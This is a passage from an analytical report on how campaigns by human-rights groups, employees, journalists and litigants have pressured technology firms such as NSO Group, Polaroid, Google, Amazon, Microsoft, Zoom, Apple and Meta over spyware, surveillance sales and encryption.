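Forensic work can also protect people without the surveillance firm's consent. Amnesty's laboratory found that Cellebrite's tools had used three previously unknown flaws in Android to unlock a Serbian activist's phone. Once researchers report such flaws, phone makers can fix them for everyone. Apple has separately set iPhones to restart after three days without use, which makes them harder to break into.

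### NSO Group

NSO had less other business to rely on than Sandvine. Sandvine also worked for ordinary internet providers in democracies, and could keep that business after leaving more than 50 countries. NSO's main product is spyware for governments. In Baron and Diermeier's model, its profit after conceding would have been much lower, so a given threat was less likely to make it concede.

Amnesty first tried to get NSO's export licence revoked. In 2019, about 30 members and supporters of Amnesty's Israeli section asked the Tel Aviv District Court to make Israel's defence ministry, which issues the licence, revoke it. Amnesty had concluded that someone tried to infect an employee's phone with NSO's Pegasus spyware in 2018. The court rejected the petition in July 2020 for lack of evidence.

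In July 2021 a group of news organisations published an investigation into NSO's spyware, Pegasus, for which Amnesty's laboratory did the forensic analysis. That November the US government put NSO on the Entity List, after finding that foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and officials. The listing did not stop the use of Pegasus. The Citizen Lab and its partners have identified 39 cases of Pegasus targeting between 2019 and 2023 in Jordan alone. NSO was still on the list when Sandvine came off it in October 2024.

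WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, called that excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The ban threatens NSO's business more than the damages do, because so many people use WhatsApp, but it can be enforced only if someone detects a violation.

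In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. As evidence, it submitted a statement from a Meta security engineer who said he had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware makers could use that information to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not "clear and convincing", as a contempt finding requires. WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" in limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information.

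A lawyer at Access Now exaggerated when she warned that demanding such disclosures would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry", since the injunction still stands and WhatsApp could return with fuller evidence. But she identified a weakness in forensic investigation as a tactic. Researchers persuade the public, courts and companies by showing how they reached their findings, and each time they may teach the spyware maker what to hide. Judges can sometimes allow evidence under seal, though the opposing company's lawyers would usually still see it.

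*Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (Citizen Lab, September 2026) confirmed Pegasus on the iPhone of a student protester in Serbia, where Cellebrite had suspended customers the year before. Governments that lose one supplier can turn to another, or may already have several.

### What did members add?

Specialists did most of the work in all three cases. Masaar, the Citizen Lab and Amnesty's Security Lab found the evidence, Access Now took it to officials, and lawyers brought the court cases. When the US government, Access Now and John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab, each explained why Sandvine changed, none of them mentioned petitions or demonstrations. Public campaigns probably have little influence over the Entity List, because appointed officials decide who goes on it.

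Amnesty is the only mass-membership organisation that played a large part in these campaigns, and its members probably helped mainly by funding it. Their regular donations help to pay for staff who can examine a small-town journalist's phone and spend months on the findings. A membership is not essential for this work, since the Citizen Lab does it at a university. But there are few such laboratories, and Amnesty's lab found the evidence that led Cellebrite to drop its Serbian customers.

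Cellebrite's record doesn't support the conclusion that it listened to Amnesty and ignored the Citizen Lab because only Amnesty has millions of supporters. The company left Bangladesh after a campaign by Access Now, which has no mass membership either. The use of spyware that Amnesty reported in Serbia was also a much plainer breach of Cellebrite's terms than the prosecutions that the Citizen Lab reported in Jordan.

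About 30 members and supporters took part directly in the Israeli court case by signing the petition. The petition failed for lack of proof, which more signatures would not have provided.

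## What happens when a company's own staff join the campaign?

Masaar and the Citizen Lab had to work out from the outside what surveillance firms had sold and to whom. Employees may already know, and a company needs them to build its products and keep them running. In each of four campaigns, staff and outside groups opposed the same sale of technology to a state: Polaroid's identity photographs in apartheid South Africa, Google's censored search engine for China, Amazon's face recognition for American police and Microsoft's cloud services for Israeli military intelligence.

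### Why staff are a lever

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats staff protest as bargaining, in which each side's power depends on how much it can hurt the other. Skilled engineers have a lot of power because they are hard to replace and a software company can't run for long with minimal staff. Google also depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, so a public row with its staff could hurt it more than it would hurt a firm with a few large clients.

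Suppose, with invented figures, that 4,000 engineers sign a letter against a contract that would bring in $15 million of profit. Managers expect 2 per cent of them to resign if the company keeps the contract. Replacing those 80 engineers at $250,000 each would cost $20 million, so the company gives up the contract. If lay-offs elsewhere leave more engineers looking for work, replacing each one might cost $100,000, and only 1 per cent might risk leaving. Replacing those 40 engineers would cost $4 million, so the company would keep the contract.

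A calculation like the first may explain why Google promised not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the programme in 2018 and a dozen engineers resigned, according to BuzzFeed News (2019). The signatories were less than 5 per cent of Google's 88,000 staff.

Employees can also supply evidence, since they see plans, customer lists and internal warnings that outsiders can't get. In three of the four cases, a leak mattered more than the threat of resignations.

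### Polaroid in South Africa, 1970–1977

In 1970 two Black employees of Polaroid, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, noticed an identity card on a bulletin board at the company's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It paired a colleague's face with an African name and a reference to South African mines, Hunter recalled in a lecture quoted by Boston Art Review. They learned that South Africa was using Polaroid products for its passbooks, which Black South Africans had to carry and which restricted where they could live and work, and they founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement.

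- 5 October 1970: Hunter and Williams began handing leaflets to colleagues.
- About 8 October: More than 200 people, mostly Polaroid employees, rallied near the headquarters.
- 21 October: Polaroid said it would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used in the pass system (The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970)).
- 27 October: The workers called for a boycott of Polaroid, which was still trading in South Africa.
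- January 1971: Polaroid announced an "experiment". It would stay, stop all sales to the government, and have its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, pay and train Black workers better.
- 3 February 1971: Hunter and Williams testified against Polaroid at the United Nations.
- 24 February 1971: Polaroid dismissed Hunter.
- 21 November 1977: Polaroid ended all direct sales to South Africa.

The workers very probably caused Polaroid's first concession. It came about two weeks after the rally and addressed the use of Polaroid film that they had brought to light. The United Nations had called for sanctions against South Africa for much of the 1960s, with no visible effect on Polaroid. But the workers had demanded an end to all sales to South Africa until apartheid ended, and Polaroid agreed only to stop sales to the government.

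Polaroid's experiment, a partial concession, then helped both those who wanted companies to stay in South Africa and those who wanted them to leave. The State Department recommended Polaroid's approach to the more than 350 American corporations there, according to the Southern Africa Committee (1978), an activist group that published a monthly magazine. In 1977 twelve multinationals signed the Sullivan Principles, a code for treating South African workers fairly that drew on the experiment. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, argues that the experiment also inspired students at Harvard and elsewhere to campaign for divestment.

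On 9 February 1971 Polaroid told staff that publicly supporting a boycott was "misconduct detrimental to the interests of the company". The next day it suspended two of the activists, Hunter and Clyde Walton, a colleague in the sales department, and two weeks later it fired them. Rubenzahl noted in *Polaroid Fires Workers* (1971) that they could appeal only to the company's own officers, because Polaroid had no union and had defeated an attempt to form one the previous summer. Williams had already left in October. He said Polaroid had forced him out, and Polaroid said he had resigned.

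*Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek 2019), a German history of the dispute, finds that the movement was small and that its activity faded after the dismissals. Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, belittled it as a movement with "its two or three people". Polaroid had more than 10,000 American employees and could do without the activists.

The sales to the government continued through Frank & Hirsch. In October 1975, Indrus Naidoo, a former employee of the distributor, got a copy of a delivery note to the United States showing that Polaroid film had gone to the Pretoria office that administered the passbooks. The American Committee on Africa, an anti-apartheid group, received the information first, and the *Boston Globe* reporter Robert Lenzner published the story in November 1977. Polaroid's investigators confirmed it. Frank & Hirsch had sent its invoices through a Johannesburg chemist's shop and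 delivered the film in unmarked cartons.

Polaroid left South Africa within days of the *Globe* story, according to the date in *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*, from the archive of the Boston public broadcaster GBH. Jelonnek dates the exit a few weeks later. On either date, the exposure was almost certainly the immediate cause, because it publicly proved that Polaroid's distributor was breaking a promise on which the company had staked its reputation. Polaroid faced other pressures too. The activist Steve Biko had died in police custody that September, and South Africa had then banned the organisation through which Polaroid funded Black education, which left little of the experiment to defend.

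Leaving South Africa was also cheap for Polaroid. Its sales there were under $5 million a year, while its worldwide sales had already passed $500 million in 1969. By Baron and Diermeier's formula, even a modest threat should have been enough to make it leave. Polaroid took seven years, which suggests its managers thought the threat had gone once they had dismissed the organisers.

The exit changed Polaroid's practice but may not have changed much for Black South Africans. Polaroid did not tell distributors in other countries to stop supplying South Africa, and the pass laws stayed in force until 1986. It is also unclear how much the passbooks had relied on Polaroid. The company had sold 65 of its ID-2 identity-card machines in South Africa, 13 of them to the military, but Jelonnek found no proof of the campaigners' boldest claim, that these machines produced the passbooks. Polaroid employees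 who defended the company admitted that about 10 per cent of passbook photographs were on its film. Polaroid ended the trade over the campaigners' narrower claim, that passbook photographs used its film, which they could document.

### Google's Dragonfly, 2018–2019

Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search engine that would hide results about human rights, democracy and protest from Chinese users. Only a few hundred Google employees knew about it until someone leaked it to The Intercept, an American investigative news site.

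- 1 August 2018: The Intercept revealed the project. Managers responded by cutting off employees' access to documents about it (The Intercept (2018)).
- Mid-August: Staff circulated a letter demanding to know more about Google's work in China.
- Early October: Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project.
- 26–27 November: Amnesty launched a petition and held protests at Google offices around the world. Google employees published a letter supporting it.
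- 17 December: The Intercept reported that work on Dragonfly had effectively ended.
- 16 July 2019: A Google vice-president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had "terminated" it.

The best account of why the work stopped is The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), which relied on sources inside the company. Google owns 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sends queries to Baidu, China's main search engine. Dragonfly's engineers collected those queries to learn what people in China searched for. They ran the same queries through Google, checked which of the resulting sites China blocked, and built a blacklist of thousands of websites.

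Google's privacy staff should have reviewed any such use of people's searches, but nobody had told them. They learned of it from The Intercept in August and confronted the executives in charge. Google then barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which were too different from the original data to make the results accurate. Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

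The leak therefore had its greatest effect by informing people inside Google who had the authority to object. Unlike petition signers, however numerous, the privacy team could point to a company rule that the project had broken, so it did not need to strike or resign.

Amnesty's petition came late in this sequence, more than three months after the privacy dispute began in mid-August. By mid-December two insiders said that leaks and protest inside and outside the company appeared to have forced executives to shelve the project, at least for the time being. Amnesty may have contributed to that, but it can't have started the process. Amnesty International UK's *Google must now fully commit to never censoring search in China* made a fairly modest claim, sharing the credit with hundreds of Google employees, more than 70 human-rights organisations and thousands of members of the public.

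The most unusual part of Amnesty's campaign was its attempt to influence Google through the company's own staff. Activists stood outside Google's London office and asked people arriving for work to sign the petition. Amnesty also contacted Google employees on LinkedIn and made a spoof recruitment video for Dragonfly. Google employees (2018) opened their letter by saying that they were joining Amnesty's call. Hundreds signed under their own names, although executives had threatened to dismiss people who spoke out about the project (The Intercept, *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, 2018). Publishing the letter on the same day as protests in eight places probably made signing a little safer, since punishing the signatories would have brought Google more bad publicity.

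Pressure from politicians is the main rival explanation. Pence made the same demand seven weeks before Amnesty did, and senators of both parties had reasons to dislike a company helping the Chinese government. *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (Gallagher, 2018) lists politicians among the critics, alongside human-rights groups and staff. But the politicians were also reacting to the leak, so the leak is the most likely original cause.

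Google stopped work on Dragonfly, its censored search app, but adopted no policy against resuming it. When BuzzFeed News asked whether "terminated" ruled out a similar app in future, a spokesperson said only that the company had "no plans" for one. Some employees doubted even this, and reported about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December 2018 and February 2019, according to TechSpot (2019). Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation". Outsiders could not check the code, so the campaign's only independent monitors were employees who could.

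### Amazon's face recognition, 2018–2021

Amazon's Rekognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces. The ACLU led the campaign against selling it to police. Its first evidence came from public-records requests to police forces, which must often disclose documents that a company would keep secret.

- May 2018: The ACLU published records of Amazon's dealings with police in Orlando and in Washington County, Oregon. With dozens of other groups, it asked Amazon to stop selling the software to governments.
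- June 2018: Amazon employees sent their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, a letter with a similar demand.
- July 2018: The ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people in police arrest photographs.
- May 2019: Shareholders rejected two resolutions. One to halt government sales won 2.4 per cent of the vote, and one for an independent study won about 27.5 per cent.
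- 10 June 2020: Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of the software.
- May 2021: It extended the pause until further notice.

The ACLU's test cost very little and gave lawmakers a personal reason to care. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the software's default confidence level of 80 per cent, although Amazon advised police to use a much higher one. The objection was fair in that a higher level would produce fewer false matches, but nothing forced police to change the setting, and those who left it at the default would get results like the ACLU's.

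None of this changed Amazon's position for two years. On 25 May 2020 a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and protests spread across the country. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition on 8 June, Amazon announced its pause on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law. The three rivals acted within four days, so a shared cause is much more likely than three separate campaigns succeeding by coincidence.

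Even so, the campaign probably shaped what Amazon conceded. Companies wanted to show that they had heard the protesters, and the ACLU had spent two years making police face recognition an obvious thing to give up. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had strengthened the link with race by reporting in 2019 that Rekognition had mistaken darker-skinned women for men 31 per cent of the time. Dixon and colleagues found that protest worked best against a visible firm under heavy media scrutiny, and Amazon fitted that description better in June 2020 than in June 2018.

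The staff letter had little traceable effect of its own. Its signatories, several hundred by their own count, were a tiny part of Amazon's workforce, and the company did not need them to keep selling a finished product. The pause was also narrower than they had demanded. It covered police but not other customers, including groups that use the software to find missing children, and it did not clearly cover federal agencies. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's list of AI projects included an FBI plan to use Rekognition.

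### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2024–2025

In 2024, a group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid began campaigning for the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing service.

- October 2024: Microsoft dismissed two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza.
- April and May 2025: Employees interrupted the company's anniversary celebration and its developers' conference. Microsoft dismissed people over both protests. It also said that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.
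- 6 August 2025: The *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.
- 15 August 2025: Microsoft ordered a second review, with an outside law firm.
- Late August 2025: Protesters set up a camp at the headquarters and occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees.
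- 25 September 2025: Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

The *Guardian* article led to a change in Microsoft's contracts in seven weeks, after more than a year of staff protest had won none. The link is unusually clear because Smith explained it. He thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get, because the company's privacy commitments stopped it from looking at a customer's data. The second review found evidence that supported parts of the story, including how much storage the Israeli ministry was using in the Netherlands.

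The protests may still have helped. The *Guardian* used leaked Microsoft documents and spoke to people in the company and in Israeli intelligence, and employees are more likely to leak when they are already arguing about the contracts. The protests also made it harder for Microsoft to let the second review stall. But it is unclear how much they mattered, and investors were also pressing the company.

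Microsoft conceded much less than the group demanded. It kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, and did not rehire the people it had dismissed. The change may also have made little practical difference. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

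### When the lever weakens

Belfield warned that the engineers' bargaining power depended on a shortage of talent and might not last. Universities were producing more graduates in the field, and companies would need fewer rare specialists as they moved from research to routine products. Belfield also pointed to the lack of unions and the use of non-disclosure agreements, which can stop employees from speaking out even after they leave.

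Companies have become less tolerant since 2018. Google did not dismiss the Maven petitioners, but in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Tactics explain some of the difference, since a sit-in, unlike a petition, breaks ordinary workplace rules. The job market probably explains some of it too, because the large technology companies began mass lay-offs in late 2022, and engineers who expect more of them have good reason to stay quiet.

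Companies can still give in to staff campaigns while they are laying people off. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in the months before it restricted Unit 8200's services, so it can't have been very worried about losing protesters. It gave in because the evidence showed a customer breaking its terms of service. Such evidence remains as useful in a bad job market, although employees risk more by leaking it.

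When staff who campaign are fired or resign, the campaign loses people who can see inside the company, but those people are then free to talk. After Polaroid fired Hunter, she kept campaigning for years, handing out leaflets at subway entrances and speaking on the radio. Amnesty International Canada's *Google - Don't be evil!* records that Jack Poulson, a scientist who resigned from Google over Dragonfly, joined Amnesty's protest in Toronto.

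Companies can also reverse what staff have won once staff stop watching. After the Maven protest, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, less than seven years later. In a 2018 email circulating the first Dragonfly letter, quoted by Belfield, two employees called organising against each dubious project in turn "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The letter's signatories asked instead for permanent arrangements, including employee representatives in ethics reviews, ombudspeople and enough openness for staff to choose what they worked on (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

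### From leak to campaign

Outside members rarely had a specific demand to make until an insider or a public record gave them one. Amnesty's petition named Dragonfly because someone had leaked the name. It also mattered how specific the leak was. Naidoo's delivery note gave the product, the date and the customer, and Polaroid could confirm it by sending people to look. A general claim that a company helps an oppressive government is much easier to deny.

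A leak also needs someone to publish it. Naidoo's document was in the United States for two years before the *Globe* ran its story, even though campaigners had it. Google's leakers went straight to a journalist and got a result within months. A large membership organisation could shorten delays like Naidoo's because it has press officers, lawyers and an audience, and because a frightened employee may find it easier to sign Amnesty's petition than to start one.

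## How have campaigners moved companies on encryption?

Campaigns over encryption meet organised opposition, unlike the protests over what Polaroid and Google built for governments. No popular movement was asking for passbooks or censored search results. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the service that carries it cannot. Digital-rights groups want companies to offer more of it, because it protects people from criminals, repressive governments and the companies themselves. Many child-protection groups want less of it, or want companies to look for images of child abuse before messages are encrypted.

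### The Clipper petition, 1994

In the early 1990s the FBI and the National Security Agency developed Clipper, a proposed system for encrypting communications that would have given government agents copies of the keys. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American membership organisation, coordinated a letter to President Clinton against it in January 1994. More than three dozen cryptographers, security specialists and privacy experts signed (CPSR, 1994). CPSR's *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper* then let anyone else add their name by emailing the words "I oppose Clipper".

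More than 47,000 people had signed the Clipper petition by 29 April, according to CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994), which called it the largest electronic petition to date. Signatures came from more than 1,300 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Apple, and nearly a thousand came from government and military sites.

The public never adopted Clipper, and the government abandoned it within a few years. The petition was only one of the pressures against it. A Time/CNN poll had found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed Clipper, and technology companies expected foreign customers to refuse equipment that American agents could unlock. Campaigners, experts, companies and most of the public were on the same side, as they have seldom been since.

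### Why Zoom gave way so quickly

The video-calling company Zoom gained millions of users in early 2020 as the pandemic kept people at home. Its privacy record was already poor. It had falsely claimed to offer end-to-end encryption, and researchers had found that some meetings passed through servers in China even though no participant was in the country. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which CPSR had helped to set up during the Clipper campaign, had complained about Zoom to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, according to EPIC's *Zoom’s Additional Encryption Measures Will Only Protect Paying Users* (2020).

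In May 2020 Zoom published a draft design for real end-to-end encryption. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, told analysts in early June that free users would not get it, because Zoom wanted to "work together with FBI, with local law enforcement" if people used the service for crime. Computer Weekly's *Activists call on Zoom to implement encryption for all* quotes the remark.

EFF and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, replied with an open letter dated 8 June (Mozilla, *Tell Zoom*, 2020). By 16 June more than 19,000 people had signed it. Mozilla reported that another 42,000 had signed a similar petition from the online campaign group Fight for the Future and its allies. On 17 June Zoom announced that it would offer the encryption to everyone.

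EFF (2020) credited the 20,000 people who had by then signed its letter, and Fight for the Future's *VICTORY! Zoom will offer end-to-end encryption to all users* (2020) stressed that Zoom's reversal came one day after the groups delivered their petitions. But Zoom published a revised technical design with the announcement, so it had probably decided before the signatures arrived. The letter could still have influenced the decision, since it had been public for nine days. Yuan (2020), in *End-to-End Encryption Update*, listed civil-liberties groups among those Zoom had consulted.

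Two senators, Sherrod Brown and Richard Blumenthal, had also criticised Zoom. *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure* (Grant, 2020) attributes the change to both Congress and the public. Zoom gave the campaigners exactly what they had asked for and dropped a position that Yuan had defended about two weeks earlier, so public criticism was very likely a cause. How much the petitions added to the senators' criticism is unknown.

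Zoom gave up little by conceding. It was already building the feature for paying customers, so extending it to free users needed little extra engineering, and businesses had other reasons to pay, such as longer meetings. Hosts would have to switch the encryption on for each meeting, and doing so would shut out anyone joining by telephone, so most meetings would still use encryption that Zoom itself could undo. Zoom also required free users to verify a phone number first, which addressed some of its concerns about abuse.

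MPower Change, a Muslim campaign group in the coalition, had demanded end-to-end encryption by default, which Zoom did not grant.

### How Apple's photo scanning would have worked

The dispute over Apple was harder to settle. In August 2021 the company announced a system for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage service. A company can run such checks on its own servers, but Apple planned to do the first part on the user's phone. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the basic design, and Apple (2021) added details later that month in a reply to critics.

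1. Child-safety organisations, such as the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), turn known abuse images into fingerprints, which are numbers calculated from what a picture looks like. Slightly cropping or resizing a picture leaves its fingerprint unchanged.
2. Apple keeps only those fingerprints that at least two organisations, working under different governments, have supplied. It encrypts this list so that users can't read it and builds it into the operating system.
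3. Before a phone uploads a photo to iCloud Photos, it calculates the photo's fingerprint and compares it with the list. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection hides the result from the phone and its owner.
4. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the result and a low-resolution copy of the picture.
5. Each matching voucher gives Apple one share of a key. Apple can reconstruct the key only when it has enough shares, and it planned to set the threshold at 30. With fewer, it learns nothing, not even how many matches there are.
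6. Above the threshold, Apple's reviewers look at the low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. If they confirm that these show abuse, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

People who did not use iCloud Photos would not have had any pictures checked.

Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to avoid false accusations. When it tested the fingerprints on 100 million ordinary photos, it got three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million innocent photos would have one false match on average and would almost never reach 30. Apple also allowed for photo libraries larger than any that existed, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion.

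The calculation seems to treat false matches as independent. Since similar pictures have the same fingerprint, a long burst of shots of one scene might produce many false matches at once. Only the human reviewer could then prevent a false accusation against the owner.

### What the critics objected to

EFF attacked the plan on the day Apple announced it. Critics worried less about chance errors than about who would control the list. Apple conceded that it couldn't check the list, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental body in the United States that may legally hold the images. A government might therefore add other images, such as a banned political poster. Apple answered that no single government could do this, because each fingerprint had to come from two jurisdictions, and that its reviewers would reject any picture that did not show abuse.

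These safeguards would probably work against a government that cheated in secret, but they are much weaker against one that passes a law telling Apple to use a different list. Mathematical safeguards can't prevent that, and once the matching software was on every phone, Apple could no longer say it had no means to comply. EFF reported that Vladimir Cortés of the free-expression group Article 19 predicted governments would use such systems to "silence dissent and critical expression". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Apple Is Finally Encrypting iCloud Backups* (2022), called the design a backdoor.

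Apple's best reply would have been that a determined government could order it to write scanning software anyway. But a demand to change a list is easier to make than a demand to build a new system, and harder for a company to resist in court.

The campaigners sometimes overstated their case. EFF said the system compared photos with a "government database", although NCMEC is a private non-profit. EFF also often discussed the photo matching together with a separate feature in Apple's Messages app, which worked differently. If parents turned that feature on for a child's account, it would blur sexually explicit pictures and warn the child. It would also notify the parents if a child under 13 viewed or sent one anyway.

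The Messages feature sent nothing to Apple or the police, but it had other problems. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* pointed out that software for recognising explicit images often makes mistakes, and EFF feared the feature would put LGBTQ children and children with abusive parents at risk.

### Apple retreats in stages

Apple first tried to improve the design. Within weeks of the announcement, it published the threshold of 30 and promised to require fingerprints from more than one country. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* treats both steps as responses to the critics.

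This didn't satisfy them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital-rights group, organised an open letter that more than 90 organisations signed. EFF, Fight for the Future and the Canadian group OpenMedia collected nearly 60,000 signatures on petitions. On 3 September Apple postponed the scanning "based on feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others" (Fortune, 2021).

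EFF has since written that Apple delayed its plans after supporters protested and delivered the petition, but at least part of that order is wrong. According to Free Speech Project's *Release of proposed Apple surveillance software to fight child sexual abuse delayed*, the protests outside Apple's shops in several American cities took place on 13 September, ten days after the postponement. The next day, during Apple's product launch, a plane towed EFF's message over the company's headquarters.

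EFF gave a good reason at the time for continuing to protest after the delay. It suspected that Apple had announced the delay to keep the controversy out of its product launch, and might bring the plan back later with few changes. These later protests can't explain the delay, but they may have made it harder for Apple to resume the plan.

In November Apple dropped the notifications to parents, but it did not drop the photo matching until December 2022. The day it dropped the matching, it also announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people store in iCloud, including their photos.

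The campaign passes the first two tests of attribution. Apple acted after the campaigners made their demand, and it eventually cancelled the plan altogether, as they had asked. The number of signatures can't have frightened Apple, since 60,000 people are about 0.006 per cent of a billion iPhone users. The threat to Apple's reputation gave the campaigners more leverage. Apple had advertised with the slogan "Privacy: That's iPhone" and called privacy a fundamental human right, so, like the canned-tuna brand that wanted to look caring, it was vulnerable to an accusation that contradicted its marketing. Scanning also brought in no revenue, so Apple lost no sales by dropping it.

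Other causes may have contributed to the cancellation, which came 15 months after the delay. Mallory Knodel, then chief technology officer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, counted the decision as a victory for campaigners but thought that Apple had also noticed opinion turning against scanning on people's devices. A human-rights assessment for Meta had reached a similar conclusion earlier that year. The specialists who explained what a government could do with the system probably mattered more than the petitions, at least up to the delay. The petitions showed that the worry had spread beyond specialists.

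Apple did not explain why it had dropped scanning until 2023. Its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, said that scanning would create "new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit", according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), and that it could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other encrypted services. In August 2021 Apple had argued that users would not need to trust it or any single government, but by 2023 it was making almost the same case as its critics. Apple had an interest in presenting the retreat as principled. But this argument makes any future return to scanning hard to defend, so it would have been an odd one to adopt if the campaign had merely worn the company down.

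### The campaign for scanning

Neuenschwander was replying to Heat Initiative, an American child-safety group that wanted Apple to scan iCloud for child sexual abuse images. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) notes that Apple had given no reason when it first confirmed that it had cancelled its scanning plan, so the child-safety campaign at least won an explanation. Other groups had supported the plan from the start. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Apple's move to proactively tackle child sexual abuse material an important step* welcomed it in August 2021 but stressed that it was only part of a solution.

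Child-protection groups' best argument is that a photograph of abuse can circulate for decades after the abuse ends, and fingerprint matching finds copies of it without anyone reading through innocent people's files. Apple's design protected privacy more than ordinary server scanning does, since Apple would have learned nothing about accounts with fewer matches than the threshold. Child-protection groups could fairly ask what kind of detection privacy campaigners would ever accept if they rejected this one.

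EFF in effect rejects all scanning on the device, because it holds that any such scanning breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption. That position is consistent, but it has a drawback that EFF's campaign material seldom discusses. *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* (2022) records that after Apple dropped its scanning scheme, it planned to extend its nudity warnings for children to more apps. These warnings may protect a child who is about to send a picture, but they do nothing about the abuse images that adults already keep in iCloud.

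Privacy campaigners can reply that children also need secure phones, and that a scanning system would put dissidents and minorities at risk in countries with no independent courts. Known images already do documented harm to particular people. Misuse of a scanning system would harm far more people in the future, but how likely that is depends on what governments do. Reasonable people can disagree about which harm matters more, though the British government's later demand made the privacy campaigners' prediction look much less speculative.

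In December 2024 survivors of child abuse sued Apple in California, arguing that it had designed a way to find known images of them and then chosen not to use it.

### Messenger and Instagram

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would extend end-to-end encryption to all its messaging services. In February 2020 the NSPCC, a British children's charity funded mainly by public donations, led more than 100 organisations in asking it to stop. They argued that Facebook reported large numbers of abuse cases to the authorities because it could see what people sent. Encryption would prevent it from seeing that content, though it could still act on users' complaints and suspicious patterns of behaviour.

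The campaign may have delayed the change, but it did not prevent it. Meta postponed its plans, saying that it needed time to get safety right, and began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default in December 2023, while child-protection groups and several governments were still objecting. Meta had already defended encryption against similar criticism at WhatsApp, an encrypted service whose users it had gone to court to protect from NSO Group's spyware.

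In March 2026, however, Meta said it would end encrypted messages on Instagram on 8 May. By June it had stopped offering them (Agenciafe, *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo*, 2026). Lovejoy (2026) recalled in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable* that Meta had spent years describing encryption across the two services as technically challenging.

Meta's official reason was that very few people used the feature. That is probably true, but Meta had done a lot to cause it. Wicho (2026) pointed out in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* that the encryption was off by default and unavailable in many places.

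The rival explanation is legal pressure over children's safety. In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid evidence that adults were sexually exploiting children through its services. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes for children in the state, including a monthly time limit and restrictions on chatbots (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

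The two penalties total $942 million, far more than any boycott described so far has cost a company. There is no proof that the trial led Meta to end encryption on Instagram, and the fact that both happened in the same month is weak evidence. But a company facing such claims has a clear reason to stay able to read children's messages, and little reason to defend a feature that hardly anyone had switched on.

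### The British order to Apple

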